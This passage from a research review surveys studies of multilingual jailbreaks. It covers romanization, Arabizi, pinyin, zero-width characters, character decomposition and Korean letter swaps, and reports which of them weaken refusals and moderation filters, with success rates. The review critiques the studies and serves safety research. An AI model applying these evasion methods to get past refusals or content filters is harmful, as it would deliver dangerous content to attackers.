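| Language | Script | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 15.0 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 94.5 | 47.5 |
| Spanish | Latin | 7.5 | 14.5 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 23.5 |
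| German | Latin | 30.5 | 30.5 | 96.5 | 98.0 | 23.5 |
| Turkish | Latin | 5.0 | 44.0 | 91.0 | 90.5 | 92.0 |
| Swahili | Latin | 37.5 | 47.5 | 72.5 | 81.0 | 85.5 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 32.5 | 45.0 | 87.5 | 85.0 | 77.0 |
| Arabic | Arabic | 17.0 | 8.0 | 96.5 | 92.0 | 79.5 |
| Korean | Hangul | 18.5 | 16.5 | 86.5 | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| Bengali | Bengali | 82.0 | 13.0 | 85.5 | 72.5 | 87.5 |
| Telugu | Telugu | 38.5 | 16.0 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 81.5 |

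Script alone does not explain these results. GPT-4o did worst in Bengali and best in Turkish, while Sonnet 4 did best in English and worst in Swahili, though Turkish and Swahili both use Latin script. On four of the six models, the template worked better on average in the five Latin-script languages than in the other five, but it worked worse in them on GPT-4o and the larger Llama.

Fragmentation doesn't explain how the languages rank either. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits Bengali only moderately, so fragmentation is unlikely to explain the 82% rate. The two Llama models share a tokenizer and so received the same tokens, but Telugu was the safest language on the smaller model, while Spanish and German were the safest on the larger one. The German rate was 98% on the smaller model and 23.5% on the larger one.

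The results also can't show how well the suffix works by itself, because the template combines it with instructions. The instructions may matter more. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), suffixes optimized on a small Qwen model kept much of their effect on a larger Qwen but succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The template tested here was optimized for GPT-4o but succeeds 15% of the time on GPT-4o and 99% on Qwen, so the suffix probably contributes little to the success rate on Qwen.

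Low rates of harmful answers in weakly supported languages may not show that models are safe in those languages. Every HarmBench rate is a multiple of 0.5%, or one request in 200, so invalid answers evidently stayed in the denominator and counted as safe. A model that writes nonsense in Telugu therefore looks more secure than one that writes a clear, harmful answer in English. This may help explain why Atil and colleagues found that Telugu was the third least safe language without an attack but the safest under both attacks. They suggest that models follow the attack prompts better in languages they know well.

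When Atil and colleagues replaced words in the logical formulas with synonyms, the unsafe rates usually changed a lot. Translators make many such word choices, so some of the differences between languages may come from the particular translations.

Neither of their defenses, the answer classifier and the self-check prompt, changes any characters. The self-check lowered GPT-4o's rate in Bengali from 82% to about 25%, hardly changed Qwen2.5-7B's rate in English, and raised the larger Llama's rate in English from 47.5% to about 84.5%. Perturbation defenses do change characters, so these results don't show how they would perform in Bengali or Turkish.

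### Harmless tasks and a required format

*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages, with prompts for each language in native script, in an automatic romanization, and in a mixture of lines from both. The average jailbreak success rate was 0.755 for native script, 0.416 for romanized text and 0.488 for the mixture. Romanization lowered the rate in every language, by 0.23 in Tamil and 0.43 in Urdu. Taken at face value, these figures mean that writing in Latin letters makes a jailbreak less likely to work.

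The benchmark's attacked tasks are harmless. Each one puts a piece of Wikipedia text inside pushy instructions, such as a demand for role-play or a fixed output format. In one example, the text is a short Odia passage about doors. The model must state in JSON whether it complies, refuses or abstains, and the benchmark counts compliance as a jailbreak. A good assistant should comply with such tasks, so a lower score can mean that the model has become less useful instead of safer.

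The refusals depend heavily on the required format. When the models had to state a decision, GPT-4o refused 65% of harmless tasks that contained no attack, and Llama 3.3 70B refused 92%. Without the required format, neither refused any, and "success" on attacked tasks rose to between 0.93 and 1.00 for every model. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also give a single example of a real safety comparison, a harmful request in Odia that several models answered in native script but often refused in romanized form.

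Some of the scores are hard to interpret. Sarvam-1 gave a valid JSON answer to only 19% of the attacked prompts, yet its success rate is 96%. The paper counts invalid answers as abstentions, not successes, so the two figures are compatible only if the success rate excludes most abstentions or follows some other rule.

The paper also reports correlations with a magnitude of about 0.3 between jailbreak success and two measures, the share of Latin letters and the number of bytes per character. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri interpret these as signs of a tokenization effect. But neither measure depends on a tokenizer, and because Indic letters take more bytes than Latin ones, the two are nearly the same measure with the sign reversed. Even if the relationship is real, a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation.

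Differences between models aren't clear evidence of a tokenization effect either. Romanization lowered the score by 0.64 on Gemma 2 9B and by 0.09 on GPT-4o. Sarvam-1's score stayed the same or rose slightly in Hindi and Tamil, although its tokenizer needs nearly twice as many tokens for those languages in Latin letters. But Sarvam-1 gave so few valid answers that its result is only weak evidence against an effect of tokenization.

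### Romanized requests and two ways for refusal to fail

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, used requests that are actually harmful and found the opposite effect. They started with 385 AdvBench requests in 18 languages, grouped into four tiers by the amount of available training text. They then produced four versions of each:

- a standard translation
- an English sentence with only its harmful words translated
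- a transliteration into another script, which for non-Latin languages means romanization
- a translation that has gone through English and back, which leaves the odd phrasing of machine translation

The models tested were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model. On Llama, the attack success rate for Hindi was 15% in Devanagari and 99% in romanized form, and the rate for romanized Chinese was 97%. On Aya, the rate for Korean was 14% in Hangul and 98% in Latin letters.

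To explain such results, Ifebi and colleagues look at activations, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside the model. They average the activations for English prompts that the model refused, subtract the average for those it answered, and scale the difference to length 1. This gives a refusal direction *r*. If *h*(*x*) is the activation for prompt *x*, the model refuses when

*r* · *h*(*x*) > *τ*,

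where *τ* is a threshold and the dot product measures how far the activation points in the refusal direction. Refusal can then fail in two ways:

- In **subthreshold activation**, the model represents the request as harmful, but the representation points mostly in other directions and *r* · *h*(*x*) stays below *τ*.
- In **semantic recovery failure**, the activations no longer distinguish harmful from harmless requests, so there is nothing to trigger a refusal.

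Testing whether a simple classifier detects harmfulness from the model's activations can distinguish the two failures. The classifier's AUROC was at least 0.85 in the first three tiers, so a Hindi or Turkish request that gets past the model is more likely to be a case of subthreshold activation. In Yoruba and Zulu, its performance fell close to chance in the later layers, which suggests that the model no longer represented the request's meaning.

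Ifebi and colleagues attribute the results for romanized text to semantic recovery failure. This is an inference, because their classifier measurements used standard translations. They also warn that their evidence is correlational, because they did not test the effect of altering the activations.

One of the results from Ifebi and colleagues looks wrong. Scottish Gaelic already uses Latin letters, so romanization should leave it almost unchanged, but on Qwen its attack success rate is 90% after translation and 0% after transliteration. Yoruba drops from 75% to 0%, and losing its tone marks might explain some of that, but hardly all. A mistake in preparing the prompts or scoring the answers seems more likely than an effect of script. Ifebi and colleagues treat the contrast between these zeros and the high Korean and Hindi rates as evidence that script determines vulnerability. The Korean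 and Hindi rates may still be right, but the zeros are poor evidence for an effect of script.

### Off-topic answers

*Minionese* counts every coherent answer as a success unless a classifier labels it a refusal. Its coherence check covers language, valid characters and length, so a fluent but off-topic answer passes. In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) tested how often this happens in ten open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model received 200 AdvBench requests in three pairs of scripts or spellings: Arabic and Arabizi, an informal romanization that uses letters and digits; Devanagari and ITRANS, a fixed scheme for writing Hindi in ASCII; and English and Leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits.

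| Requests | Refused | Off topic | On topic | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 93.2% | 1.2% | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| Arabizi | 25.4% | 64.2% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Hindi, Devanagari | 92.5% | 1.4% | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| Hindi, ITRANS | 31.8% | 57.5% | 8.7% | 2.1% |
| English | 98.0% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| English, Leetspeak | 47.8% | 51.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Off-topic answers replaced most of the lost refusals. On-topic answers were no more common in Arabizi than in Arabic, and many of them contained nothing dangerous. Specific harmful content appeared in 1.0% of all 12,000 answers, and in at most 4.5% of the answers for any combination of model and rewriting. Most answers stopped after 96 tokens, which might have cut off harmful details, but tests with 256 tokens gave similarly low rates.

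The two studies found similarly low refusal rates when they tested Llama-3.1-8B on romanized Hindi versions of AdvBench requests. The model failed to refuse 99% of them in *Minionese* and 91% in Bin Safi's test. But in her test, only about 25% of the answers were on topic. If the same is true in *Minionese*, most of its successful attacks on romanized Hindi produced answers that would be useless to an attacker.

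This would also explain why *IndicJR* reports the opposite result. *IndicJR* counts an attack as successful only if the model takes on the task and states that it complies, whereas *Minionese* counts any response that isn't a refusal. If a model often misreads romanized text, the misreadings would therefore make it look safer in *IndicJR* and less safe in *Minionese*. Scoring a single set of answers by both rules would test this explanation.

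Models can often work out what a rewritten request means when asked, so "misread" may be too strong a word. Bin Safi showed models a rewritten request with four possible meanings and compared the probabilities they gave to the four answer letters. The models wrote nothing, so they could not refuse. Qwen3-4B identified 78.5% of the Arabizi requests, compared with 25% for guessing, but refused only 5% of them when it received them as ordinary prompts. In all 12 cases where a model could handle the test format, it identified far more requests than it engaged with, whether by refusing or by answering on topic. The answer choices may give the model hints, and Bin Safi acknowledges that the test and refusal might use different internal representations.

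Asking the model to convert the request to its language's native script and then answer the converted version provides further support. Refusals rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and rewriting. Gemma 3 4B refused 86% of ITRANS requests, up from 34%. The gains were smaller for Arabizi, which has no standard spelling and is harder to decode. This method resembles normalization, except that the model does the conversion, and it fails if the model decodes a dangerous word as a harmless one.

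Off-target answers, which neither refuse nor do what the prompt asks, also affect results for languages in their usual scripts. *TukaBench* (2026) tested African languages and found that switching from English mainly increased these answers, while attack success rose on some models and fell on others. Among the Latin-script languages, those with more training text had fewer jailbreaks and fewer off-target answers. Amharic did not fit this pattern. The paper suggests this is because tokenizers split its Ge'ez script into small pieces, but Amharic was the only such language tested, so the effect of script cannot be separated from the effects of the language's other features.

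A stronger model can reverse which languages appear safest. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested models that read both text and images in 12 languages. Two models that had learned other languages mainly from translated instructions gave fewer unsafe answers in languages they knew poorly, but they also refused less. Malik and colleagues call this "safety-by-failure". Qwen3-VL, which had multilingual data throughout its training, refused substantially in every language and was safest in English. It was least safe in the languages that had seemed safest on the weaker models. Low attack rates on small models therefore don't reliably predict how more capable models will behave.

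### When the model does understand

Misreading does not explain every safety failure in these settings. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) measured whether models accept harmful requests that involve using a tool. Romanizing Hindi and Chinese made four closed commercial models accept more of these requests. Tokenization, or at least the number of bytes per character, is unlikely to explain the differences between languages in that study. Bytes per character had no significant relationship with acceptance across seven languages, and Igbo, which is written in Latin letters, had one of the largest gaps from English.

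*SpeechJBB* (2026) tests spoken requests and scores off-topic answers separately from jailbreaks, so a model that doesn't understand a request can't raise the jailbreak rate. Mixing two languages made the requests harder to understand, and compliance with harmless ones fell from 70.9% to 55.7%. Poorer comprehension alone should have lowered the jailbreak rate too, but it rose from 16.39% to 20.92%. Speech involves no script, so the result shows only that poor comprehension and weaker safety can occur together.

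Romanization also makes harmful text harder for models to recognize when they act as filters. *BanglaShield* (2026) asked six models to classify prompts by severity. On average, they labelled 47.0% of the unsafe prompts in Bengali script as safe, and 63.4% of the romanized ones. Cohere's Command A+ labelled 87.8% of the romanized unsafe prompts as safe. An earlier Cohere model, Command A, also had one of the largest drops from romanization in *IndicJR*. Both results could come from trouble reading romanized text, but a filter that lets a harmful request through is a safety problem whatever the reason, especially if the model behind it reads the text better.

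*Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* (Aswal and Jaiswal, 2025) reports that informal phonetic spellings can weaken refusals even when a model still understands the request.

Gemma 3 27B, the largest model Bin Safi tested, read Arabizi better than the others. It also had the highest rates of on-topic answers (14.0%) and specific harmful content (4.0%) in Arabizi, which may be a sign that these attacks could work better as models improve. It still refused 74% of the Arabizi requests, compared with 97% in Arabic. Bin Safi did not test the strongest commercial models, which may read Arabizi better still but may also refuse such requests more reliably.

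### A separate representation for romanized text

One might expect a model to treat romanized Hindi as either Hindi or English. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, found that it does neither. They measured how often each neuron in a model was active for text in each language, and kept the neurons that responded mainly to one language. They did this separately for native and romanized versions of the same sentences and compared the two sets *A* and *B* by their Jaccard similarity:

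*J*(*A*, *B*) = (number of neurons in both sets) / (number of neurons in either set).

A value of 1 means the two sets of neurons are identical. Romanized and native-script versions of the same language usually scored below 0.3, and romanized text and English scored near zero. Even removing the accent marks from romanized Hindi activated a largely different set. Shuffling the words in each sentence had much less effect, so these neurons respond more to spelling than to grammar. The separation persisted in larger models, with eight and nine billion parameters, although they understood romanized text better.

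This suggests one reason safety training in Devanagari or English might not carry over fully to romanized Hindi. But Verma and colleagues selected neurons that respond to particular languages, which leaves out neurons that respond to the same meaning in any language. Low overlap among the selected neurons is therefore compatible with the model representing the content similarly across languages and scripts, and with Bin Safi's finding that a model can often identify a romanized request without refusing it.

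She found a similar separation with a different method, which breaks activations into features that are easier to interpret. Native and rewritten requests shared fewer of their main features than paraphrases in the same script did, and changing the script reduced the overlap more than changing the language. The overlap fell in the same way for harmless requests, so the effect is not specific to dangerous content.

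In Gemma 2 9B, removing the refusal direction found in Arabic turned all 17 Arabizi refusals into compliance. Removing the English direction did the same for only 12 of 41 Leetspeak refusals, though the model read Leetspeak well. Refusals of rewritten text can therefore use the same mechanism as refusals in the original script, as with Arabizi, or depend partly on something else, as with Leetspeak.

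### Suffixes in other languages

None of the benchmarks above isolates the optimized suffixes that SmoothLLM and perplexity filters target. The template in Atil and colleagues' study includes one, but combines it with instructions. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri tested whether English attack instructions transfer to tasks in South Asian languages, and reported average success rates of 0.59 to 0.69. Their attacks contain no optimized suffix, and the tasks are again harmless.

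A search found one study that optimizes suffixes in several languages, Jacobsen's (2025) master's thesis, *Security Alignment of Large Language Models via Jailbreaking Attacks*. Jacobsen tested Llama 2 and Vicuna in Germanic, Slavic and Indo-Aryan languages. Both models were more vulnerable in the monolingual setting, and the multilingual results were "more ambiguous". Both models are old and were trained mostly on English, so even a clear result might not apply to current ones.

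The search found no study that takes a suffix optimized on English requests, without added instructions, and tests it on the same requests in another script. Research has instead examined transfer across prompts and models. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the best predictor of transfer was how strongly a suffix pushes the model's activations away from refusal.

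Ifebi and colleagues found that the main refusal direction in English also separates harmful from harmless requests in many other languages, though not in those with the least training text. An English suffix that suppresses this direction might therefore also work after a request in another well-supported language, such as Korean. However, the search tunes a suffix to the particular tokens before it, and a Korean request changes all of them.

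The closest available evidence on whether attacks transfer between languages comes from images. Malik and colleagues made small changes to images so that two models would describe them wrongly in one language, and the same images usually caused errors in the other languages too. But an image reaches the model as the same numbers whatever language the prompt is in, and no tokenizer splits it. An image can also be changed by tiny, continuous amounts, whereas a suffix search has to replace whole tokens. The image results make transfer between languages plausible for text, but we can't use them to estimate how often a suffix would still work in another script.

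## Perturbations native to Chinese, Korean, Indic and Tibetan writing

Translation and romanization change a whole request, but people who want to disguise a word usually change only one letter, one sound, or one part of a character. Each script has its own smallest edit that makes a word look different but leaves it recognizable to a native reader. In English, this is usually a single letter.

Tools that imitate English typing errors insert, delete or replace a character, or swap it with its neighbour, as Ghosh, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2024), in *Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations?*, describe in their review of earlier attacks. In other scripts, the same operations on code points change units of the wrong size or kind:

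| Script | What a native disguise changes | What an English-style typo does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | The sound of a character, or a component inside it | Removes or replaces the whole character |
| Korean | One letter inside a syllable block | Removes or replaces the whole syllable, if the text is composed |
| Devanagari and related scripts | A consonant for a consonant, or a vowel sign for a vowel sign | May leave a vowel sign attached to the wrong character |
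| Tibetan | A syllable, usually made of several code points | Changes one letter or mark within the syllable |

The Tibetan row describes the only Tibetan unit for which this section has results. Tibetan syllables consist of letters, so smaller edits are also possible.

### Chinese characters by sound

Chinese readers can recover a word from its pronunciation. Few would hesitate over 北京 (Beijing) written as "Bei京". *CSSBench* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how such spellings affect refusals in ten open models with at most eight billion parameters, from the Qwen3, MiniCPM4, Hunyuan and Pangu families. It used about 900 harmful requests in six domains: illegal activities, privacy leakage, health misinformation, fraud and hate, adult content, and public and political safety. Only the sensitive words in each request were altered, in one or more of four ways. The averages below are over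 the ten models.

| Pattern | What changes | Average attack success | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinyin | The pronunciation in Latin letters replaces characters | 36.1% | 31.0–39.1% |
| Symbol mixing | Letters, digits, emoji or spaces replace or interrupt parts of a word | 36.0% | 31.9–39.0% |
| Zero-width | Invisible characters split a word | 30.5% | 26.8–36.6% |
| Homophones and variants | Characters with a similar sound or shape, or in traditional form, replace the usual ones | 28.9% | 25.0–35.0% |

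A filter could delete the invisible characters before the model reads the prompt, but the other three patterns are harder to remove. Traditional characters, for example, are also the standard way to write Chinese in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and neither NFC nor NFKC converts them to simplified ones.

The ranking of the patterns is less certain than it appears in the table. Pinyin and symbol mixing differ by at most 1.1 percentage points on every model, probably because the two groups contain mostly the same requests. The homophone percentages are consistent with a group of only about 60 requests, where one answer changes the result by 1.7 points.

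Attack success was about 31% to 39%. One of the paper's tables gives it as 30.6% to 47.4% overall, but according to the text those figures are composite error rates. They combine unsafe answers to harmful requests with refusals on a set of 250 harmless questions about sensitive subjects, weighted by the number of each.

The difference matters because some models were safe mainly by refusing a lot. Hunyuan-0.5B and Qwen3-8B had similar attack success rates, about 32% and 35%, but the composite rates imply that Hunyuan-0.5B refused roughly 87% of the harmless questions and Qwen3-8B roughly 16%. These refusal figures may be unreliable, because the paper describes the refusal measure as a classifier's label for whether a response is safe, and that label would be the same for a safe refusal and a safe, helpful answer.

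Zhou and colleagues wrote the harmless questions with the help of a language model instead of translating an English set. Literal translations often read like survey questions, and some lose the ambiguity that made the English questions useful. A crude filter classifies the English phrase "kill a child process" as violent, but the Chinese translation may read as plain technical language. A question about the literary value of the sexual passages in *Jin Ping Mei*, a classic Ming novel, is a better test of a Chinese filter.

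Comparing altered requests with clean Chinese versions shows how much of the attack success comes from the alterations. Averaged over the six domains, Qwen3-8B's attack success rate rose by 48% in relative terms, from about 22% to 35%. The rates for Qwen3-1.7B and the two Pangu models rose by 26% to 45%, while those for the three Hunyuan models fell by 6% or 7% and MiniCPM4-0.5B's hardly changed. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lack of an increase to the weaker models' high attack success on clean requests, which left little room for a rise. That isn't very convincing for Hunyuan-1.8B, which started at about 34% and had ample room to rise. A model may fail to give a harmful answer simply because it can't decode the altered words, as with the off-topic answers to romanized requests.

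Attack success also varied with task format. It was about 45% to 65% on open questions, about 30% on multiple choice, and usually lower on true-or-false questions. The overall rate therefore depends on a benchmark's mix of formats as well as on the models and the altered words.

### Chinese characters by shape

Many Chinese characters consist of components that are themselves characters. The character 加 ("add") contains 力 ("strength") and 口 ("mouth"), so a writer can split it into 力口 and still be understood. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this decomposition in *SinoGlyphBench* and compare it with cross-script substitution, which replaces components with similar-looking characters from other scripts, such as Japanese katakana.

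The task is moderation, so the models label texts instead of answering requests. The 980 source texts fall into four classes: hostile to a group, abusive towards an individual, benign, or too unclear to judge. Twelve models labelled each text before and after alteration, which produced 176,916 matched pairs across the settings. Alteration raised the rate of missed harmful texts by 6.1 percentage points and the rate of false alarms by 4.7 points. Accuracy on the four labels fell by 5.0 points.

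The alterations also made the models get wrong 24.3% of the decisions they had originally got right. Because the models were correct on only about half of the unaltered texts, this lowered accuracy by about 12 points. Other decisions changed from wrong to right and restored about 7 points, leaving a net drop of five. The alterations made the decisions unstable more than they pushed them in one direction. People also found the labels difficult. Before two annotators reconciled their answers, their agreement score (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.333, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

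Wang and colleagues also found that edits disrupted many decisions even when the words that determine the label were left unchanged. Altering only the surrounding text preserved 81.6% of the originally correct decisions, compared with 77.3% when only the label-determining words were altered and 68.3% when both were.

The averages hide large differences between models. The table gives the share of originally correct decisions that survived when the researchers altered characters throughout the text, in a balanced subset of 157 items:

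| Model | Decomposition | Cross-script substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98.1% | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.6% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.2% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3% | 62.8% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 51.9% | 43.3% |

Cross-script substitution was harder than decomposition when models received text, but decomposition was harder when they received images of the text. On this subset, across all extents of change, the models that read images kept 80.7% of correct decisions under cross-script substitution and 78.1% under decomposition. An image preserves the resemblance between a katakana character and a Chinese component, which their code points do not. Warning the model that the text might contain disguised characters helped by only one to two points on average, although it raised GPT-5.5's cross-script figure from 66.7% to 76.8%.

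Two annotators each looked at 572 altered characters without context and identified the original in 99.1% of cases. They got every cross-script form right, but the published percentages imply there were only about 30 of these. The test used single characters, so it doesn't measure how easily people read a sentence in which every character that can be altered has been.

### Korean syllable blocks

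The Korean surname 김 (Kim) is a single syllable block, with the initial consonant ㄱ, the vowel ㅣ and the final consonant ㅁ. There are 19 initial consonants, 21 vowels and 28 possibilities for the final position, including none, so Unicode needs 19 × 21 × 28 = 11,172 code points for the complete blocks. It arranges them by a formula:

code point = 44,032 + 588 · *i* + 28 · *v* + *f*,

where *i*, *v* and *f* are the positions of the initial, vowel and final in their lists, counting from zero. For 김 these are 0, 20 and 16, which gives 44,608.

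Each Korean block has 18 + 20 + 27 = 65 neighbours that differ from it in one position. A typo generator that replaced 김 with a random Korean block would pick one of these neighbours about 0.6% of the time, and a generator that drew its replacements from ASCII never would.

Edits that look equally small to a reader can also change a byte-level tokenizer's input by very different amounts. Replacing the final ㅁ in 김 with ㅂ, the next final consonant in Unicode order, gives 깁 and changes only the last of the syllable's three UTF-8 bytes. Replacing the initial ㄱ with ㅋ gives 킴 and changes all three.

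Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *PHISH in MESH*, tested one-letter and two-letter changes on detectors of Korean hate speech. Their program, PHISH, replaces letters with others that sound similar, in 10%, 20% or 30% of the syllables that allow it. The detectors were three small Korean models, all trained on unaltered comments. The table shows F1 scores on KoLD, one of the two datasets:

| Detector | Unaltered | 30%, one letter | 30%, two letters |
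|---|---|---|---|
| KLUE-BERT | 75.1 | 66.4 | 56.6 |
| KLUE-RoBERTa | 72.6 | 60.8 | 41.6 |
| KCBERT | 77.5 | 72.6 | 69.2 |

KCBERT was trained on online comments, which already contain informal and disguised spellings. The alterations also produced fewer "unknown" tokens in KCBERT than in KLUE-BERT and KLUE-RoBERTa. With one changed letter in 30% of the eligible syllables, the unknown-token rate on KoLD rose from 0.5% to 4.7% for KCBERT and from 0.6% to 19.2% for both KLUE models. Unknown tokens erase part of the text, so they probably explain some of the damage. They can't explain all of it, because the damage was greater for KLUE-RoBERTa than for KLUE-BERT. Many newer models use byte-level tokenizers, which don't produce unknown tokens, so this source of error may not affect those models.

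As a defense, Kim and colleagues gave the detectors the text's pronunciation as a second input, without training them on altered text. The stronger version, seq-MESH, raised KLUE-BERT's F1 under the heaviest alteration from 56.6 to 70.9. It raised KCBERT's from 69.2 to 72.7. Seq-MESH also improved KCBERT on unaltered text, to 81.4, so the drop caused by alteration was slightly larger, at 8.7 points instead of 8.3.

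The paper takes the better scores on ordinary comments as a sign that people already use such spellings. That may be true, but seq-MESH also adds layers to the model, and the extra layers alone could raise the scores. A version that replaces existing layers instead of adding new ones improved KLUE-BERT and KCBERT by less than one point on unaltered text.

### A wider set of Korean disguises

Changing letters by sound is only one of the ways Korean writers disguise text. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, studied disguised posts on travel and map sites and sorted the changes into five classes:

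- **Sound:** a similar letter replaces the usual one, much as "krazy kat" stands for "crazy cat".
- **Shape:** a similar-looking block replaces the usual one. In a popular joke spelling, 멍멍이 ("doggy") becomes 댕댕이.
- **Other scripts:** part of the text appears in Latin letters or Chinese characters, or a foreign word appears in Hangul.
- **Order and spacing:** syllables change places, or spaces move.
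- **Decoration:** symbols and emoji surround the words without changing them.

An English typo generator produces one of these perturbations by accident. When it swaps two neighbouring code points in composed Korean text, it swaps two syllables, which belongs to the fourth class.

The dataset, KOTOX, starts from 2,294 pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. Lee and colleagues made three altered versions of each pair, applying two, three or four classes of change, for a total of 6,882 altered pairs. Without the neutral sentences, a detector could learn to treat odd spelling as a sign of toxicity.

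They then trained a detector based on XLM-R, a multilingual model, on either the original or the altered sentences. The version trained on original sentences had an F1 of 95.1 on original text but only 53.7 on altered text. Training on altered sentences raised F1 on altered text to 89.6, recovering about 87% of the loss, and slightly raised F1 on original text to 96.3. For HateBERT, a detector built for English, the same training raised F1 on altered text only from 65.9 to 71.7.

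The same rules produced the training and test sentences, so these scores don't show how well the detector would handle disguises that the rules omit. A check on 144 disguised reviews from real websites tested only whether models could restore the original text. Training on KOTOX improved restoration of these reviews, but less than it did for the constructed sentences. Qwen2.5's score on chrF, which measures overlap in character sequences on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 11.4 to 22.0 on the real reviews and from 15.3 to 36.3 on KOTOX.

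Three native speakers restored 500 sentences with an average chrF of 82.1, more than twice the trained Qwen2.5's score. GPT-4.1 reached 52.6 with five examples in the prompt. Most of the alterations therefore left enough information for a reader to recover the sentence, but the models failed to use it.

### Indic consonants and vowel signs

In scripts such as Devanagari, a plausible misspelling usually replaces one consonant with another or one vowel sign with another. Ghosh and colleagues tested such changes in 12 Indian languages on sentiment, paraphrase and inference tasks, using four classification models. They compared swaps between characters that sound alike, swaps between characters that look alike, and a baseline of random swaps within consonants and within vowels.

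Random replacements did the most damage. On the sentiment task, IndicBERT's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 19.4% with random replacements, 27.6% with similar-sounding ones and 46.2% with similar-looking ones. The order was the same for the other three models.

In all three conditions, a search program tried many replacements in the most influential words and kept the ones that most reduced the model's confidence in its answer. The random condition allowed more candidates, so the program had more chances to find a harmful one. For IndicBERT, it tried about 44 inputs per sentence in the random condition, compared with 39 for similar sounds and 29 for similar shapes. The results therefore don't show that a random typing error is worse than a natural spelling mistake. A single random replacement, made without any search, might do much less harm.

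The random changes also made the text harder for people to understand. Native speakers rated 50 sentences in each of two languages. The average grammar score for Hindi fell from 4.6 to 3.4 with random changes, but only to 4.3 with similar-sounding ones. In Bengali, readers' accuracy in identifying the sentiment fell from 98% to 68% with random changes. Some of the models' errors therefore probably reflect a loss of meaning. The comparison between random and similar-sounding changes is a little unfair, because raters heard recordings of the similar-sounding ones, and a recording hides most of what is odd about a misspelling.

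If a perturbation defense replaced characters with others from the same class, vowel signs would stay attached to consonants, but these results suggest that the prompt could still become hard to read.

Languages that share a script differed in how well they withstood the attacks. Hindi was more vulnerable than Marathi on all three tasks, although both use Devanagari. Bodo, which also uses Devanagari, did worst in the one task that included it. The Dravidian languages, such as Tamil and Malayalam, generally did best. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that one changed character matters less in the longer words of Dravidian languages, and that Bodo did poorly because it lacks training text.

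The study dates from December 2024. The 2026 *IndicDetect* benchmark, described earlier, also includes misspelled Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, but it tests detectors of AI-written text, so its scores can't be used to update the study's results.

### Tibetan syllables

Tibetan marks the boundary between syllables with a small raised dot called a tsheg. In *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!*, Cao, Dawa and colleagues (2023) treat the syllable as a unit between the character and the word. They fine-tuned two sizes of CINO, a model for minority languages in China, on three tasks. A search program then replaced whole syllables with others that occur in similar contexts, until the model's answer changed.

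| Task | Average length in syllables | Syllables changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News titles | 16 | 1.6–1.7 | 67–69% | 31–34% | 75–76% |
| News documents | 689 | 39–42 | 75–76% | 37–42% | 67–71% |
| Sentiment | 28 | 2.7–2.9 | 74–78% | 51–52% | 64–66% |

Fewer than two changed syllables were enough for most titles. The larger model was not consistently sturdier than the smaller one.

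Attack success here apparently counts any change in the model's answer, including a change from wrong to right. The sentiment task has only two answers, so changing a wrong answer always makes it right. If success is counted this way, the figures imply that about 30% of the successful sentiment attacks corrected a mistake. The drop in accuracy is a better measure of harm.

Cao and colleagues report no test with human readers. This is a bigger problem here than for the Korean and Chinese studies because syllables that occur in similar contexts need not sound alike, look alike or mean the same thing. In English, "north" and "south" occur in similar contexts, but swapping them changes the meaning. Some of the altered Tibetan texts may therefore belong to a different class, in which case the model was right to change its answer.

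The tsheg itself also affects accuracy. The source dataset had spaces in place of the dots, and restoring the dots raised accuracy on titles from 66.2% to 67.6% for the smaller model and from 67.9% to 70.4% for the larger one. A cleaning program that removes the tsheg as optional punctuation would therefore remove something these models use.

The paper appeared at a workshop in July 2023, though it was not posted online until December 2024, and CINO dates from 2022. The results may therefore be a poor guide to how current models handle Tibetan.

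### Comparing the studies

All six studies found that changes of these kinds can cause large losses, but the sizes of the losses aren't comparable.

| Study | Amount changed | Test with readers | Task | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, Chinese | Sensitive words only | None reported | Refusing harmful requests | Small open chat models |
| Wang and colleagues, Chinese | Every character with a listed variant, in the chosen part of the text | Single characters | Labelling harmful text | Recent commercial and open models |
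| Kim and colleagues, Korean | 10–30% of eligible syllables | None reported | Detecting hate speech | Small Korean classifiers |
| Lee and colleagues, Korean | Two to four classes of change per sentence | 500 whole sentences | Detecting and restoring toxic text | Older classifiers, GPT-4.1 and open chat models |
| Ghosh and colleagues, Indic | One character in each of about 7–18% of words | Hindi and Bengali sentences | Sentiment, paraphrase, inference | Older classifiers |
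| Cao and colleagues, Tibetan | About 6–11% of syllables | None reported | News topics, sentiment | Older classifiers |

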